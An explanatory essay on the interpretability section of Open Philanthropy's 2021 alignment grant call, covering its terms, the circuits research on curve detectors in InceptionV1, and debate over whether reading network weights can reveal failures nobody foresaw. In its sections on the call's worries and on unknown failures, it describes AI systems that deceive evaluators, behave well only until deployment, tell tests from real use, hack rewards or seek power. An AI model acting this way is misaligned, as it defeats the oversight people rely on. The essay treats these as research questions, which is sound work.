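# The interpretability section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for AI alignment proposals

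## What the 2021 call was and who wrote its interpretability section

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large American philanthropic funder, invited researchers to apply for grants to work on AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended, even though the systems may be more capable than the designers. The *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* named four research directions. One was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems. Chris Olah, who had worked on interpretability on and off for about seven years, wrote the document explaining what applicants in that area should aim for. He asked for progress towards reverse engineering neural networks, which means studying a trained network to recover an algorithm that a person can read and follow. Auditors could then use that understanding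 to catch unforeseen safety problems.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but for most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). It began supporting AI safety in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and by the time it changed its name it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion.

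In 2021 the staff were also changing how they looked for grants, most of which they had found through their own searching and networking. Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* reported over $400 million in recommended grants for the year and several new programmes that took open applications, in the hope of finding people the staff would otherwise have missed. The alignment call was also open to anyone, whether at a university, a company or neither.

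### Neural networks, and what it means to interpret one

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small units, the neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed rule. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is the constant and f is the fixed rule, often "keep the sum if it is positive, otherwise give zero". The result, a, is the neuron's activation. For example, if a neuron has two inputs with weights 3 and −1, and b is zero, inputs of 0.5 and 2 give a sum of −0.5, so the activation is zero. If the first input rises to 1, the sum is 1 and the neuron becomes active. One neuron can excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one.

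Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input (such as the colour values of an image's pixels), later layers receive activations from earlier ones, and the last layer gives the answer. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, measures how wrong the network's answers are on many examples, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Olah noted in an August 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that the connections between neurons usually stay fixed and only the weights change. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters.

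A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. To generate text, a program picks one of these, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The largest language models of 2021 had hundreds of billions of parameters. Developers can train such a model further on human judgements. People rate its outputs, developers turn the ratings into a reward signal, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs receive higher rewards.

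Training produces a working program that no programmer wrote. Olah told 80,000 Hours that people might dispute what "interpretability" covers, but that he wanted to know how these systems perform tasks for which nobody can write the code directly. He compared neurons to the variables of a computer program and weights to its instructions. A researcher who has worked out what the neurons stand for can then read off the weights how the network computes some of them from others. This approach, called mechanistic interpretability, explains a network's behaviour by the computation its parameters carry out. It is narrower than interpretability in general, which also includes, for example, highlighting the pixels that most influenced a classifier's decision without explaining what the network did with them.

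### The worry behind the call

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the call for Open Philanthropy, wrote its account of the risk and warned that it might not represent the views of the organisation as a whole. They thought it plausible that later this century AI systems would do the vast majority of productive labour more cheaply than people. They feared that systems more capable than humans would acquire undesirable objectives and then gain and hold power in unintended ways, until people lost most or all influence over the future. They also argued that companies and armed forces would have a reason to deploy a powerful system with doubtful objectives if it were cheaper or quicker to build than one whose objectives its makers could be highly certain of.

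Beckstead and Bergal described four ways that an obvious remedy, having people reward good behaviour during training, could go wrong. In Open Philanthropy's August 2021 draft, they had grouped these as two failures, each with a deceptive variant, which makes the logic easier to see than the flat list in the final text.

The first problem is inadequate human feedback. Some behaviour is so complex that people cannot judge its consequences in a reasonable time, or at all, so they reward the wrong things. Using simple measures does not avoid the problem. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Cotra imagined a powerful model trained to maximise quarterly profits, whose easiest strategy may involve stealing money or manipulating whoever keeps the records. In the deceptive variant, the system has learned undesirable objectives during training and has a sophisticated model of its evaluators.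 It deliberately acts in ways that look good to them but have bad consequences.

Competent misgeneralization can happen even when feedback is plentiful and correct. The system behaves well in the range of situations that occur in training, called the training distribution, but outside that range it keeps its skills and pursues something else. For example, suppose a booking system was trained only in offices where travellers always wanted the cheapest ticket. Its training would not distinguish "find the cheapest ticket" from "find the ticket this person wants", so in a new office it might keep booking cheap tickets for people who needed to arrive on time. In the deceptive variant, the system behaves well in training because good behaviour gets it deployed. Beckstead and Bergal took this case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent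 system would behave well under test whether or not its aims were friendly, so passing the test is weak evidence about its aims.

Interpretability fits this scheme a little awkwardly. In a footnote, Beckstead and Bergal said the call focused on methods that provide human feedback throughout training, and mentioned arguments from a system's internals as another possible approach. Reading a network's weights does not in itself provide feedback. But in both deceptive cases the behaviour raters see is good, so more ratings of the same behaviour will not help much, and the internals are one of the few other places to look. Beckstead and Bergal themselves tied interpretability to competent misgeneralization and to failures that nobody had anticipated.

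### The four directions and the contents of Olah's section

Each direction had a short description in the main call and a longer document of its own.

- **Measuring and forecasting risks.** Steinhardt, in *Measuring and forecasting risks*, with input from Beth Barnes, asked for ways to measure concrete dangers. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well by means its designers did not intend.
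- **Techniques for enhancing human feedback.** Cotra's document sought general methods for producing good reward signals on tasks that people find hard or expensive to judge.
- **Interpretability.** This was Olah's.
- **Truthful and honest AI.** The aim was systems that avoid saying false things (truthful) and accurately report what they believe (honest), while still doing well on standard benchmarks.

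Olah's section first argues for reading networks as one reads code. It then sets six requirements for projects, the first being that research should map a network's parameters to algorithms people can understand. Next it lists five questions of special interest for safety, including what controls whether a language model generates true or false statements. Three of the five concern truth, deception or stored knowledge, so the section overlaps a good deal with the fourth direction. It differs in method, because Olah wanted to find the answers inside the model.

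He also set one aspirational goal, to reverse engineer an entire modern network. At the time, no one had done this for any non-trivial network. He described three research directions under this goal. Applicants could discover new features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a wheel, and a circuit is a group of connected features with the weights that compute some from others. Applicants could also look for ways to scale this work to much larger models, or tackle polysemanticity, in which some neurons respond to several unrelated features.

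The section ends with looser ideas. Olah suggested designing networks that are easier to interpret without making them less capable, and finding out what changes inside models when an ability appears suddenly as they grow. He also proposed comparing two models so that auditors need to check only the differences. His last idea concerned circuits in which the network multiplies activations together, as happens in transformers, the design behind modern language models.

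Olah and the organisers said they were particularly interested in proposals about scaling to larger models. But in a comment on *Interpretability*, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he was especially excited about work on small parts of models "without worrying too much about scalability".

### Who wrote the section

Olah wrote the interpretability section, so its by-line, which names only Bergal and Beckstead, is misleading. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), the contents page for the call on the discussion site LessWrong, also lists only those two for interpretability ("abergal" is Bergal's user name). For the other three directions, it credits Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Owain Evans alongside the organisers. The interpretability post, published on the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2021, begins with a note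 that Olah wrote it. When a reader of the copy that Bergal and Beckstead put on LessWrong found the by-line confusing, Bergal replied that Olah had written the text with some feedback from her and Beckstead. They had submitted it on his behalf because they did not want to commit him to being responsible for the post or answering comments.

Olah was by then at Anthropic, an AI company he had helped found. He had previously spent four years at Google Brain and then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020. Anthropic had 17 people at the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, in which he described its "big bet on interpretability" as unusual. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described him as the company's interpretability research lead.

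Olah was describing a research programme that he led. His web page gives his occupation as "reverse engineering artificial neural networks into human understandable algorithms", which is nearly the same as the goal the section sets for applicants. His main evidence that such work was possible came from the Circuits thread, a series of articles from his OpenAI years in *Distill*, a journal he had co-founded. His example of interpretability revealing an unexpected problem came from an image-model study that he had also worked on at OpenAI. Bergal and Beckstead's post says openly that the successful projects would most likely resemble Circuits, though other ideas were welcome. Olah's involvement doesn't make his claims wrong, and few people could have described the methods better. But he was advocating his own approach, so results from researchers outside his teams are a better test of those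 claims.

The call was also in some tension with what Olah said elsewhere that year. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers with small budgets could still contribute, because one organisation can train a model once and many people can then study it. He admitted a "selfish interest" in promoting that answer. But in the same interview he argued that the most valuable safety research would need the largest models, and that people working on models produced by others would be roughly one to three years behind, with academic labs at the slow end. University researchers were an obvious audience for the call. Open Philanthropy did offer to pay for access to OpenAI's larger language models, mainly for the feedback and truthfulness directions, but that access let customers fine-tune and query a model without seeing its weights. Outside applicants who wanted to do mechanistic work on language models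 were therefore largely limited to public ones. Open Philanthropy named two, GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, the latter of which has about 6 billion parameters.

### From the August draft to the final terms

Open Philanthropy first posted an incomplete draft of the call on the Alignment Forum and asked for comments within about a week. The organisers said they were unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage. When asked whether later calls would cover other AI systems, they said that this one was "an experiment for us" and that they did not yet know.

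Only the measurement and feedback directions had documents that readers could open. The interpretability heading had an empty placeholder for a link. The one-paragraph description beneath it was word for word the same as in the final call, so the outline of the direction was settled by August. However, forum readers could not comment on Olah's requirements or questions through that draft. Most of the practical terms changed before October.

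| | Draft, August 2021 | Final call |
|---|---|---|
| Normal limit on a request | $750,000 | $1 million |
| Normal limit on length | 2 years | 2 years |
| Project description | Under 10 pages | 2 to 5 pages, not counting references |
| Deadline | 1 December 2021 | 10 January 2022, then 17 January |
| First-stage results | Early February | Late February |
| Final decisions | Early March | Late March |

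Open Philanthropy extended the deadline by a week at a late stage, and the copy of the call it posted on the Alignment Forum still gives the original date, 10 January.

Applicants sent a CV, a budget, an estimated duration and a project description. In the description, they had to set out the project's steps, what a good outcome would teach, and how that outcome would reduce the risks Beckstead and Bergal had described. Applicants who wanted more than $1 million had to explain why the work could not fit within the normal limits. In its draft application form, Open Philanthropy encouraged heavier spending on computing than academic grants usually allow and capped a university's overhead at 10% of direct costs.

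Reviewers assessed applications in two stages. Applicants who passed the first stage might get follow-up questions or an interview before the final decision. Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $15,700,072 in grants through the call. Each grant covered a single project and could not be renewed, although staff might invite grantees who did outstanding work to apply for larger, longer grants. Every grantee had to send Open Philanthropy a three-page progress report every six months and a final report at the end of the project.

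## How parts of image networks had been reverse engineered by 2021

Olah's main evidence came from a single image classifier, InceptionV1, which Google researchers had designed several years earlier to sort photographs into categories. It has around 10,000 neurons. In the Circuits articles, Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI set out to study it neuron by neuron, and they got furthest with ten neurons that respond to curved lines. These neurons appeared during training, even though training only rewarded the network for naming what was in the photograph.

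### Features and circuits

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. One curve detector can therefore respond to curves anywhere in the image. The weights linking a neuron to one in the next layer form a small grid, say 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning one that assigns each input a single number. The features they studied were directions in a layer, which are weighted sums of the layer's neurons, and were often single neurons. They called a feature meaningful if it responds, even noisily, to a property of the input that a person can state.

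Within a circuit, a direct link can only join features in adjacent layers. If both features are single neurons, the strength of the link is the weight between those neurons. If they are directions n₁ and n₂, and W is the table of weights between the two layers, the strength is

n₁ W n₂ᵀ

Suppose the feature n₁ combines two neurons in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8, and those neurons connect to a later neuron with weights 2 and −1. The feature's weight to the later neuron is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4, so the feature weakly excites that neuron even though one of its two parts inhibits it.

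This kind of explanation differs from a saliency map, which highlights the influential pixels in one image. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the curve neurons show clocks. A saliency map might highlight the rim of the clock in one photograph, but the next photograph would need a new map. A circuit explanation names the earlier features and the weights that turn the rim into a high activation, and the same weights apply to every image.

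A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they predict some property. If a probe identifies dogs accurately, the activations carry information about dogs, but the network may never use it, or the probe may rely on something that merely tends to accompany dogs. Olah and colleagues raised a similar problem with comparing neurons across networks: a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be different features. Reading the weights into and out of each neuron is one way to tell them apart.

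### Testing whether a neuron detects curves

Researchers can form a hypothesis about what a neuron detects by looking at feature visualizations and at photographs that strongly activate it. A program makes a feature visualization by repeatedly adjusting an image to increase the neuron's activation. For ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1, both kinds of image showed curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each neuron responded most strongly to a different orientation.

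Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, split the hypothesis into four claims:

- **Causality.** The neurons respond to curves and not to something else that tends to appear with curves.
- **Generality.** They respond to a wide variety of curves, whatever the colour, brightness or texture.
- **Purity.** They have no meaningful second function.
- **Family.** Together they cover all orientations.

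Feature visualization is good evidence of causality because everything in the finished image is there to raise the neuron's activation. The images always contained curves, even when the team rewarded the program for producing different kinds of image. But an image that maximizes a neuron's activation may reveal little about how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs. The team therefore studied how one neuron, 3b:379, responded to the photographs in the dataset. It fired (had an activation above zero) in only 11% of cases. Clear curves in the preferred orientation produced the strongest activations, and imperfect curves produced weaker ones. Curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation inhibited the neuron most.

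Nick Cammarata then sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves in an opposing orientation, without seeing the neuron's activations. The activations cleanly separated the four groups. However, strong activations are so rare that most images in the dataset that would count as curves seem to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. They did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual way to show how many real cases a detector misses.

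Cammarata and colleagues instead measured how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average output, which gives more weight to strong activations. If a neuron had an activation of 10 on 10% of images and 500 on another 1%, the weak activations would add 1 to its average and the strong ones would add 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noise, and when they visualised what had driven the neuron, many of the images outside the two curve groups contained subtle curves. This supports their explanation, but labels from someone outside the team would have been more convincing, because Cammarata was labelling images for his own team's hypothesis and had begun to see afterimages of curves.

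Tests with drawn curves avoid the labelling problem because the researcher already knows each curve's orientation and radius. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference. The team also drew angles to check whether the neurons responded to any shape with roughly the right orientation. Angles did activate them, but the activation grew as the team rounded the corner into an arc.

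The same drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could move the neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The team suspected that changes to individual pixels could have an even larger effect. So "curve detector" is a fair description of how the neuron normally behaves, but it does not guarantee how the neuron will respond to an image designed to fool it.

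To test the family claim, the team took photographs that activated one neuron and rotated them. As that neuron stopped firing, the next one started. The ten neurons left two large gaps in the range of orientations. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, covered some of the missing orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported further curve detectors in the gaps. These were not apparent from individual neurons but were found using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The original study was therefore right about the family but incomplete, because it mostly looked for one feature per neuron.

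### Reading the weights

To learn how a network produces a neuron's response, and not only what the neuron responds to, researchers had to read the weights from the previous layer. Neurons come without labels, so in *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) used feature visualizations as labels. They picked a neuron, found the earlier neurons with the largest weights to it, and drew each grid of weights beside the feature visualizations of the two neurons it connected.

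The curve detectors in layer 3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues concentrated on the early curve detectors in layer 3a. When an early detector and a later one have the same orientation, the grid of weights connecting them has strong positive weights along a curve and small negative or near-zero weights around it. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

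As a simplified example of why this works, suppose three squares of the grid lie on the curve. At each square, the early detector with the same orientation has a weight of 2, and the one with the opposite orientation has a weight of −2. The later neuron's constant is −3.

| What is in the image | Sum of weighted inputs | After adding the constant | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matching curve across all three squares | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 | 3 |
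| A matching fragment in one square | 1 × 2 = 2 | −1 | 0 |
| A curve facing the other way across all three squares | 3 × (−2) = −6 | −9 | 0 |

The negative weights probably also suppress what the team called "echoes", the weak responses of early curve detectors to curves facing the wrong way. Curve detectors in layer 3b do not have these echoes. In the example, suppose a curve facing the other way also produces an echo of 0.3 in the same-orientation detector at each square. The echoes add only 1.8 to the later neuron's sum, while the opposite detector subtracts 6.

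The early curve detectors are built from simpler features. The first layer mostly contains detectors of edges and colour contrasts. The next layer combines edge detectors so that the exact position of an edge matters less, and the one after that assembles short edges into lines and very small curves. Layer 3a builds its curve detectors from these. After layer 3b, the network uses the full curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. These later uses are also evidence that the neurons detect curves, since a curve detector should feed into features that contain curves. One apparent curve detector in layer 4a turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans viewed from an angle.

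Claims about a circuit are also falsifiable, because a researcher who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when someone edits its weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, and these responded to drawn curves much as the detectors learned in training do.

Reading weights in this way is a simplification that can hide real connections. Between layers 3a and 3b, the signal passes through a narrow layer that compresses many neurons into a few. The 5 by 5 grids come from multiplying the weights on either side of that layer, which ignores the rule that sets negative activations to zero. Voss and colleagues gave the example of a boundary detector that responds to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. An earlier neuron that responds to fine texture excites the detector by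 one route and inhibits it by another. The two routes cancel when the weights are multiplied, so the neurons look unconnected even though the earlier one strongly influences the detector.

The researchers also had to choose which connections to study, and they generally chose the largest, though every neuron has many small weights as well. Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much these mattered, and the role of many of the smaller weights into the curve detectors remained unexplained. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to know how the network detects curves, but it matters more to an auditor looking for a rare exception.

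### How rotation shortens the description

The ten curve detectors are nearly copies of one another, and so are their circuits. If one rotates the image, a different neuron in the family fires, and its grids of weights are rotated versions of the first neuron's. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, called this equivariance. For two neurons a and b and a rotation T, they wrote the pattern as

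W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

In words, the weights between two neurons depend only on how far apart their orientations are, once the grid has been turned to match.

An image network might have four early curve detectors and four later ones, with each set oriented at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If every early detector connects to every later one through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, there are 16 grids and 400 weights. But there are only four possible differences in orientation, so a researcher who understands one grid for each difference can get the other 12 by rotation. This reduces the description from 400 weights to 100. With ten evenly spaced orientations in each layer, 100 grids would reduce to 10.

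In his section, Olah estimates that symmetry can simplify early vision by a factor of up to 50, but he doesn't show a calculation. Rotation through ten orientations would not save that much, but some families also vary in other ways. Colour contrast detectors, for example, vary in both orientation and hue. If two families each had ten orientations and five hues, each would have 50 neurons, and symmetry would reduce the 2,500 grids between them to 50. A factor of 50 is therefore possible, but it requires large families and near-perfect symmetry.

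The symmetry in InceptionV1 is only approximate. Olah and colleagues warned that one neuron in a family might have slightly different connections or a small exception, which a description of the whole family would miss. Finding the families also took considerable work. Rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, where left and right versions of a feature are more typical, and describing a mirrored pair together saves much less work than describing a family of ten.

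The team tested their understanding by training another network in which they forced half the neurons to have 16 rotated copies. They found analogues of several InceptionV1 families in it, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and parting fur. This supported their prediction about which features would have rotated copies, but it could not show that networks learn such copies by themselves, because the team had built the rotation in. The network's accuracy was "abysmal", as they had not tried to tune it, so the test is weak evidence about whether such designs could compete.

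Erdogan and Lucic later applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They trained autoencoders on synthetic images and found that a single matrix could explain how activations changed when the images were rotated. Building this symmetry into sparse autoencoders gave features that were more useful in later tasks.

### Branches, and the same features in other networks

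Olah also mentions larger-scale structure. Most layers of InceptionV1 divide into four branches, which process information separately before their outputs rejoin. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that related features tend to gather in the same branch. All 30 curve-related features in layer 3b are in a single branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If features fell into branches at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰.

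That rules out chance, but the branch uses 5 by 5 grids, larger than those of its neighbours, and larger grids might suit curves better. Grid size can't be the whole explanation, because, as Voss and colleagues pointed out, the 5 by 5 branch in layer 3a contains no curve detectors. It specialises in colour, and holds all nine of that layer's detectors for black and white versus colour. Voss and colleagues suspected a feedback loop in training, in which the early part of a branch learns features that its later part can use, and the later part comes to depend on them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) has since reported specialised branches in the network's later layers, with similar features in branches of the same grid size from one layer to the next.

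Universality is the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If it holds, researchers can reuse what they learn from one network when they study the next. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four well-known image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They had also seen a couple of simple features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection.

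In 2020, "Zoom In" described the evidence that circuits are universal as anecdotal. Showing universality would require finding the same features over several layers of several networks, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them, which the paper had not done. In the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted in October 2021, Olah wrote that features and circuits "are often universal". The Circuits articles support that for some simple visual features, but they give much less reason to expect it of complicated features or of language models.

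### How far the work had gone

According to Olah's section, the curve circuit was the largest that anyone had reverse engineered, at about 50,000 parameters. A language model with 100 billion parameters is two million times that size. The section also describes InceptionV1 as by far the closest any network had come to being fully reverse engineered, at about 30% of its neurons.

Thirty percent of around 10,000 neurons is roughly 3,000. That count doesn't show how well the researchers understood each neuron, or how many of the weights between neurons they could explain. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a short label doesn't fit them well. Olah did not say how much evidence he needed before he counted a neuron, but it was probably far less than there was for the curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors and spent months.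 At that rate, 3,000 neurons would have taken a small team decades, though they said the basics of a family of neurons are usually clear at a glance.

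## The argument that reading a network's algorithm would expose unforeseen failures

Olah wanted much more research like the work on curve detectors. Curve detectors are harmless, but he thought such research would help with dangerous failures that people had not thought of. In the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted, he divided the possible safety failures of neural networks into known and unknown problems. He thought it reasonable to hope that testing and human feedback would deal with the known ones, but he saw much less of a plan for the unknown ones.

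### Known and unknown safety problems

Olah defined a known safety problem as one that developers can easily anticipate before they deploy a model or easily observe in its behaviour, such as a chatbot insulting its users. An unknown safety problem is one that nobody thought to test for and that people rating the model's answers would not obviously correct.

Some failures fall between these definitions. Suppose a bank builds an assistant and foresees that a caller might talk it into revealing another customer's balance. Testers try this in 10,000 conversations, and the assistant refuses every time. But it reveals the balance if the request comes in Welsh near the end of a long conversation, which no tester tried. The bank anticipated the problem, so it counts as known, yet testing missed it. Olah acknowledged that even when people anticipate a problem, they may not know whether training has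 discouraged it enough. It is clearer to ask separately whether anyone foresaw the failure and whether tests trigger it.

| | Tests trigger the failure | Tests never trigger the failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone foresaw it** | Developers see it and can train against it | The request in Welsh; the treacherous turn |
| **Nobody foresaw it** | It turns up in the results as a surprise, if anyone notices | An unknown problem in the full sense |

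"Treacherous turn" is Bostrom's name for the deceptive case in which a model behaves well only until training ends. People have written about this failure for years, so it is not unforeseen, but tests may never trigger it.

More testing helps the bank but does not help much here. If a model fails in a fraction p of the conversations that testers sample from, the chance that N independent tests all miss the failure is

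(1 − p)ᴺ

If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, 10,000 tests will miss it about 99% of the time, and 3 million tests will miss it about 5% of the time. But if a model can tell tests from real use and misbehaves only in real use, no number of tests will reveal the failure.

This distinction affects how much interpretability an auditor needs. An auditor worried about a treacherous turn knows roughly what to look for, such as signs inside the model that it has recognised a test. Olah's call for full reverse engineering makes most sense when the worry is failures nobody has imagined, because the auditor then has no such target and has to read the network's algorithm to see what is there.

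### The argument in five premises

Olah gave his reasoning in a few paragraphs. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Testing and human feedback fix only the problems that people anticipate or observe.
2. In ordinary software, engineers catch many of the other problems by understanding the code.
3. A network's parameters resemble the assembly instructions of a complex computer program.
4. Researchers can translate those parameters into algorithms that people can read.
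5. Auditors who read the algorithms would notice faults that nobody had foreseen.

The claim about testing is too strong, because broad testing can find things nobody was looking for. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. It also found something few people would have written a test for, the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic described in its Claude 4 system card, in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes. Olah's argument still holds with the weaker premise that testing cannot reveal failures that don't occur under test.

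Code review is also less reliable than the analogy suggests. The Heartbleed bug, an accidentally omitted length check in the OpenSSL encryption library, was in publicly readable code for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. A defender of Olah's argument can reply that review is worth doing even if it catches only some faults, and that engineers who understood Heartbleed could fix it exactly and look for the same mistake elsewhere.

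Olah also mentioned systematic verification, in which engineers prove that a program meets a written specification. This covers only the properties that the specification's writers thought of. It would help with the bank's problem, if anyone could specify "never reveal another customer's balance" precisely, but not with a failure that nobody imagined. For unforeseen failures, the analogy depends on reviewers reading code and noticing something odd. Those reviewers usually know what the program is for, and the programmer has left them names and comments.

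A network's parameters come without names or comments. Engineers can reverse engineer programs from assembly instructions, the low-level commands a processor carries out, even though those lack names and comments too. But those programs generally began as source code that a person wrote in parts, each with a purpose. Nobody wrote source code for a neural network, so there may be nothing similar to recover. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made this point in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), calling it an assumption that AI reasoning happens through specific processes people can grasp. They quoted the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

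Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The curve detectors are one case that supports them. Hinton's remark does not count against this case, because it rules out simple rules, whereas the curve circuit is a long, intricate algorithm that people could still follow. It is an open question whether researchers could also extract and understand how a language model decides whom to trust.

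Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued that readable translations would leave out the cases that matter most. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind might be a paragraph long. Condensing the weights that much discards rare cases that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in rare cases. An auditor could therefore have a correct general account of the model and still miss the exception that causes harm. The curve circuit has this gap because many of its small weights are unexplained.

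An auditor's description of a network could be too long for one person to keep in mind and still be useful, if the network divides into pieces that people can check separately. Teams of engineers already divide the work on operating systems this way. Paul Christiano, in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), expected many neurons to be "complicated messes involving unfamiliar concepts" that often make sense only alongside other neurons. He suggested that researchers could still aim to write an algorithm that they fully understand and that performs as well as the network, even without a simple explanation of each neuron.

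The last premise, that auditors would notice the faults, seems the weakest. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that a feature is not dangerous or safe in itself. A neuron that responds to guns might mean that the system is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a dangerous gun. Olah could answer that circuits show what the network does with the feature. That helps, but Segerie also pointed out that some behaviour depends on things outside the network. If a system follows the rule "consult a recipe book and do what it says", a perfect reading of the rule reveals little about what the system will do, and language models routinely follow instructions in their input.

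Segerie also quoted an argument from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that is harder to answer. A model can be deceptive without planning any deception at the time an auditor inspects it, just as a cleaning robot can work in a factory without a plan for what it would do in a jungle. The model might behave well simply because it reasons that obeying an overseer is a good way to gain influence, so an auditor who looked for a plan to deceive could correctly find none.

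One can reply that something in the parameters must still make the model behave badly when its situation changes, so a complete reading would include it. I think this reply is right in principle, but finding the failure this way would take a lot of effort. The auditor would have to notice an innocent-looking rule, then work out what it leads to in a situation nobody has seen.

### What the neurons in CLIP showed

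Olah's evidence that reading a network can reveal unanticipated problems came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. According to his section, researchers found neurons in CLIP for many personal attributes besides race, gender and age, such as religion, disability, mental health, pregnancy, parenthood and LGBT identity. They could also see, for example, that a neuron for Asian culture increased the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured", and that an LGBT neuron increased the probability of "I feel accepted".

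Olah argued that work on bias in machine learning tends to focus on a few categories, such as race and gender. Someone testing CLIP with a standard list might therefore never have asked about pregnancy or parental status. Looking at what the neurons responded to had an advantage over testing against a list, because the researchers could notice such categories without thinking to ask about them.

The CLIP example is weaker evidence that an audit would work. Discrimination law in many countries already covers attributes such as pregnancy, religion and disability, so this kind of problem was familiar, even if its full extent in CLIP was not. A neuron that responds to pregnancy also shows only that the model represents pregnancy, which isn't discrimination and may be necessary for describing photographs. The link between a culture and feeling pressured is more troubling, because it shows the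 attribute affecting the model's output. But someone who had thought of that link could also have tested CLIP for it without examining its neurons, by comparing how it scored the phrase against different photographs.

The most important limitation of the CLIP study is that nobody planted problems in the model and counted how many the researchers found, so we can't tell how many they missed. The neurons they found also had meanings that people could recognise, which made them easier to find than a problem spread across many neurons with several meanings each. The study shows that exploring a network can reveal things nobody asked about, but tests with planted problems are needed to support the claim that auditors would find most of what matters.

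### Partial understanding, and training a model to hide

Christiano thought interpretability could help well before researchers understood a whole network. He feared that powerful AI might deliberately do something destructive that no one wanted. He doubted such a failure would surprise people if they had a reasonably complete account of how the network was thinking, since they could see that it behaved well only because they were watching. He thought even a partial account could clarify disputes about how models would behave in new situations. The simplest benefit he saw was a much clearer warning, which might not be enough to get the problem fixed but would be a start.

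An auditor who has only a partial account of a network is more likely to spot a dangerous mechanism if they can recognise it from fewer of its parts. Suppose the mechanism has three parts and researchers understand a random 30% of the network, about the share of neurons Olah gave for InceptionV1. The chance of spotting the mechanism is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, if seeing any one part is enough, but only 0.3³, or under 3%, if the auditor has to see all three.

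Even if one part is enough, 66% is optimistic, because the 30% that researchers understand isn't random. They usually start with the parts that are easiest to read. Christiano himself worried that in larger models the most interpretable parts get easier to understand while the least interpretable parts, "where in some sense we should be aiming", get harder.

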